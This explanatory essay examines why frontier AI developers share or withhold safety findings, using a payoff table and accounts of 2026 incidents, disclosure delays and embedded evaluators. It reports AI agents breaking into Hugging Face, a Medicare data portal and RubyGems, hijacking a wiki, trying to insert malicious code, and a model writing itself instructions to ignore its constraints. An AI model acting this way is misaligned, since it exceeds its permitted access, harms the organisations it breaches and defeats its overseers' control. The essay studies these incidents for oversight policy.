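A company that expects to fall behind has a reason to share while it is ahead. In the first case of the leader's decision, sharing cost the leader a net $40 million. Suppose the leader loses that much in every round, and the company behind gains $90 million from what it receives. Suppose also that each company shares whenever it leads, but stops for good if the other stops. A company's expected gain or loss then depends on how often it expects to lead.

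| Rounds in the lead, out of ten | Lost by sharing ($ million) | Gained from the other company's findings ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −200 | 450 | 250 |
| 7 | −280 | 270 | −10 |
| 9 | −360 | 90 | −270 |

A company that leads half the time comes out well ahead, although it loses money every time it gives. The arrangement stops paying for a company that expects to lead more than about 69% of the time. (A company that cares more about this year than next would stop sooner.)

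A developer that never leads would gain $900 million over the ten rounds and give nothing, because it never has findings the others lack. Taking turns in the lead gives companies a reason to share with one another, but no reason to include a company that always trails. They might still include it because they fear it will have an accident, or because it pays them.

The exchanges that have become public mostly involve companies near the top. In 2025, VentureBeat reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models. Anthropic argued that such tests work better when organisations compare notes, since no single team can think of every useful scenario. Even a well-informed leader can learn from this, because a rival may find flaws in the leader's model that its staff never thought to look for. But journalists also follow these companies most closely, so exchanges with smaller ones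 may have gone unnoticed.

Taking turns works only if the other developers notice when the leader stops sharing. PayNet could check a lender's files against public records, but nobody can easily check whether a developer has reported every flaw it has found. The leader must also expect to need the others again, which it would not if it believed its next model would put it permanently ahead.

### The best model and the most findings

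The company at the top of a capabilities index doesn't necessarily know the most about what can go wrong. It may be the first to have a model capable of some dangerous act, but it will find out only if somebody looks for that capability.

In the summer of 2026, during a security evaluation without adequate safeguards, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Matias and Zhang, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Anthropic, for instance, announced the same month that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

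These developers had been running the tests themselves, but had not noticed or had not reported what their models did. If they had not noticed, they learned from a rival's report what to search for. A finding like this is worth much more than the single unit it adds to the pool, because it can help every other member make findings from its own records.

Many more incidents may remain undiscovered. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*, relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. The company that investigates fastest could end up with the most findings, even if its models are only third or fourth best.

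Some findings come from outside the industry. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions in the real world. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the result does not show how often ordinary products would do this. Still, the test gave a government body information about the models that their developers may not have had.

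### How the incidents became public

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, but some other incidents came out later without its help. In the spring, its agents hijacked a dormant German wiki. OpenAI officials knew and chose not to disclose it, and the public learned of it from Reuters in early September, as The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* recounts. OpenAI later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

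Victims did not always learn of breaches promptly either. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June 2026. The government did not find out until September, according to ACS's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for tracking and disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. In one case, an unreleased model had written itself instructions to ignore its normal constraints. OpenAI cautioned that the reports describe individual cases and don't show how often models behave this way.

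Laws that require companies to report incidents contributed little. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, independent researchers and government evaluators. California officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

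Public reports also tend to come late and leave out details that rivals need. Manifold Security, a security vendor, compiled 59 publicly reported incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the start of these incidents to their disclosure was 70 days, and that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. A rival that reads such a report learns that it should check its own systems, but often not what to change.

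Seventy days is also longer than the median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index. A developer that waited that long could easily have lost its lead before it disclosed, so the disclosure might do it little competitive harm. Manifold's data omit unreported incidents, so the true delays could be much longer.

The Forum keeps its exchanges confidential, so it is unclear what the companies told one another, including whether OpenAI warned the other members about the Hugging Face attack before it told the public. The Forum's May 2026 brief suggests that near misses and other minor incidents belong in voluntary channels because they often fall below the threshold for formal reports. By OpenAI's own description, the wiki episode was this sort of incident. If OpenAI shared it with the Forum, the club served its purpose even though the public heard nothing. If it did not, the other members had to rely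 on Reuters, as the public did.

### What the companies got in return

Disclosure did little to spare OpenAI from blame. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action. According to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of the incidents and joined more than 20 other state attorneys general in urging Congress to regulate large AI models.

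Australia's government responded to the Medicare breach by announcing a new regulator, mandatory incident reporting and significant penalties for companies that don't comply. It also accepted a recommendation to consider criminal penalties for the worst failures. The rules would apply to every frontier AI company that operates in the country, so OpenAI's incident may also burden its rivals.

It is harder to say whether these reactions will make companies more open. According to the Forum's brief, companies share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Australian announcement sets no limits on how information in incident reports could be used, although the government's review recommended exploring protections for those who report. On the other hand, the government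 objected to the inadequate disclosure as well as the breach, while Australia's prime minister called the breach's direct implications minor. A developer might conclude that reporting an incident early is better than letting someone else reveal it.

The leading developers may have gained more influence over the rules. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 15 September it was working with the other two companies on such a body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that it would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, without government oversight. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. They had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan did not win enough support within the Trump administration.

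On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. It also provides for the companies to meet regularly and set standards. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that this could let them cooperate on safety without breaching antitrust law. A lawsuit already accuses four of the companies of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products.

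But all six signatories can attend the meetings, no matter how little they have told the public or one another, so this influence is not a selective incentive for sharing findings.

OpenAI said it published its six reports because decisions about AI should rest on evidence that outsiders can examine. This may well be sincere, but OpenAI may also have hoped to win back trust after the Reuters story, or expected other incidents to come out anyway. It had responded to the story by promising to develop criteria for disclosing such behaviour, and the reports appeared within weeks of the story. The timing suggests that outside pressure had some effect, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI would have published without it.

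### Evaluators inside the companies

A developer that shares through the Forum or discloses voluntarily can still decide, one finding at a time, what to reveal. Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company, could remove some of those decisions from the developer's control. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give such evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

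Like a lender that joined PayNet, a developer that admits an evaluator commits itself before it knows what the evaluator will find. It gives access instead of individual findings, and it can't as easily withhold the most embarrassing ones.

Evaluators can also now examine a model earlier in its development. Until recently, they often received it only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests that late could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has since become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the argument, but a test of the finished model could hardly have prevented an attack that took place before the model was finished.

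Earlier in the year, several developers had given some of this access to METR, a non-profit evaluator, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' reasoning, and they gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. But METR could publish only the private information that the companies approved.

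The new arrangements vary in how independent they are. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that other evaluators have called for a ban on significant commercial ties of this kind. Anthropic later also gave a six-person METR team employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, some security specialists praised the decision, though one of them, Jacob Krell, objected that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company.

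OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo can publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, which should make it harder for OpenAI to restrict access unnoticed. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge because the evaluators will not have an employee's access.

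Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

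Signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. This would extend outside checks to Meta and xAI as well as to the companies that have disclosed the most. An auditor can be useful even at a developer with no findings to trade, so it suits companies that always trail more than an exchange does.

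Rivals will see only the findings that the evaluators publish. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. A report that a claim is false might warn other companies to check their own models without revealing how the developer trained its model, so the leader's competitive loss could be small. METR will also work at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it finds a serious flaw at one, it will know to look for the same flaw at the other, even if it can't tell the second company why.
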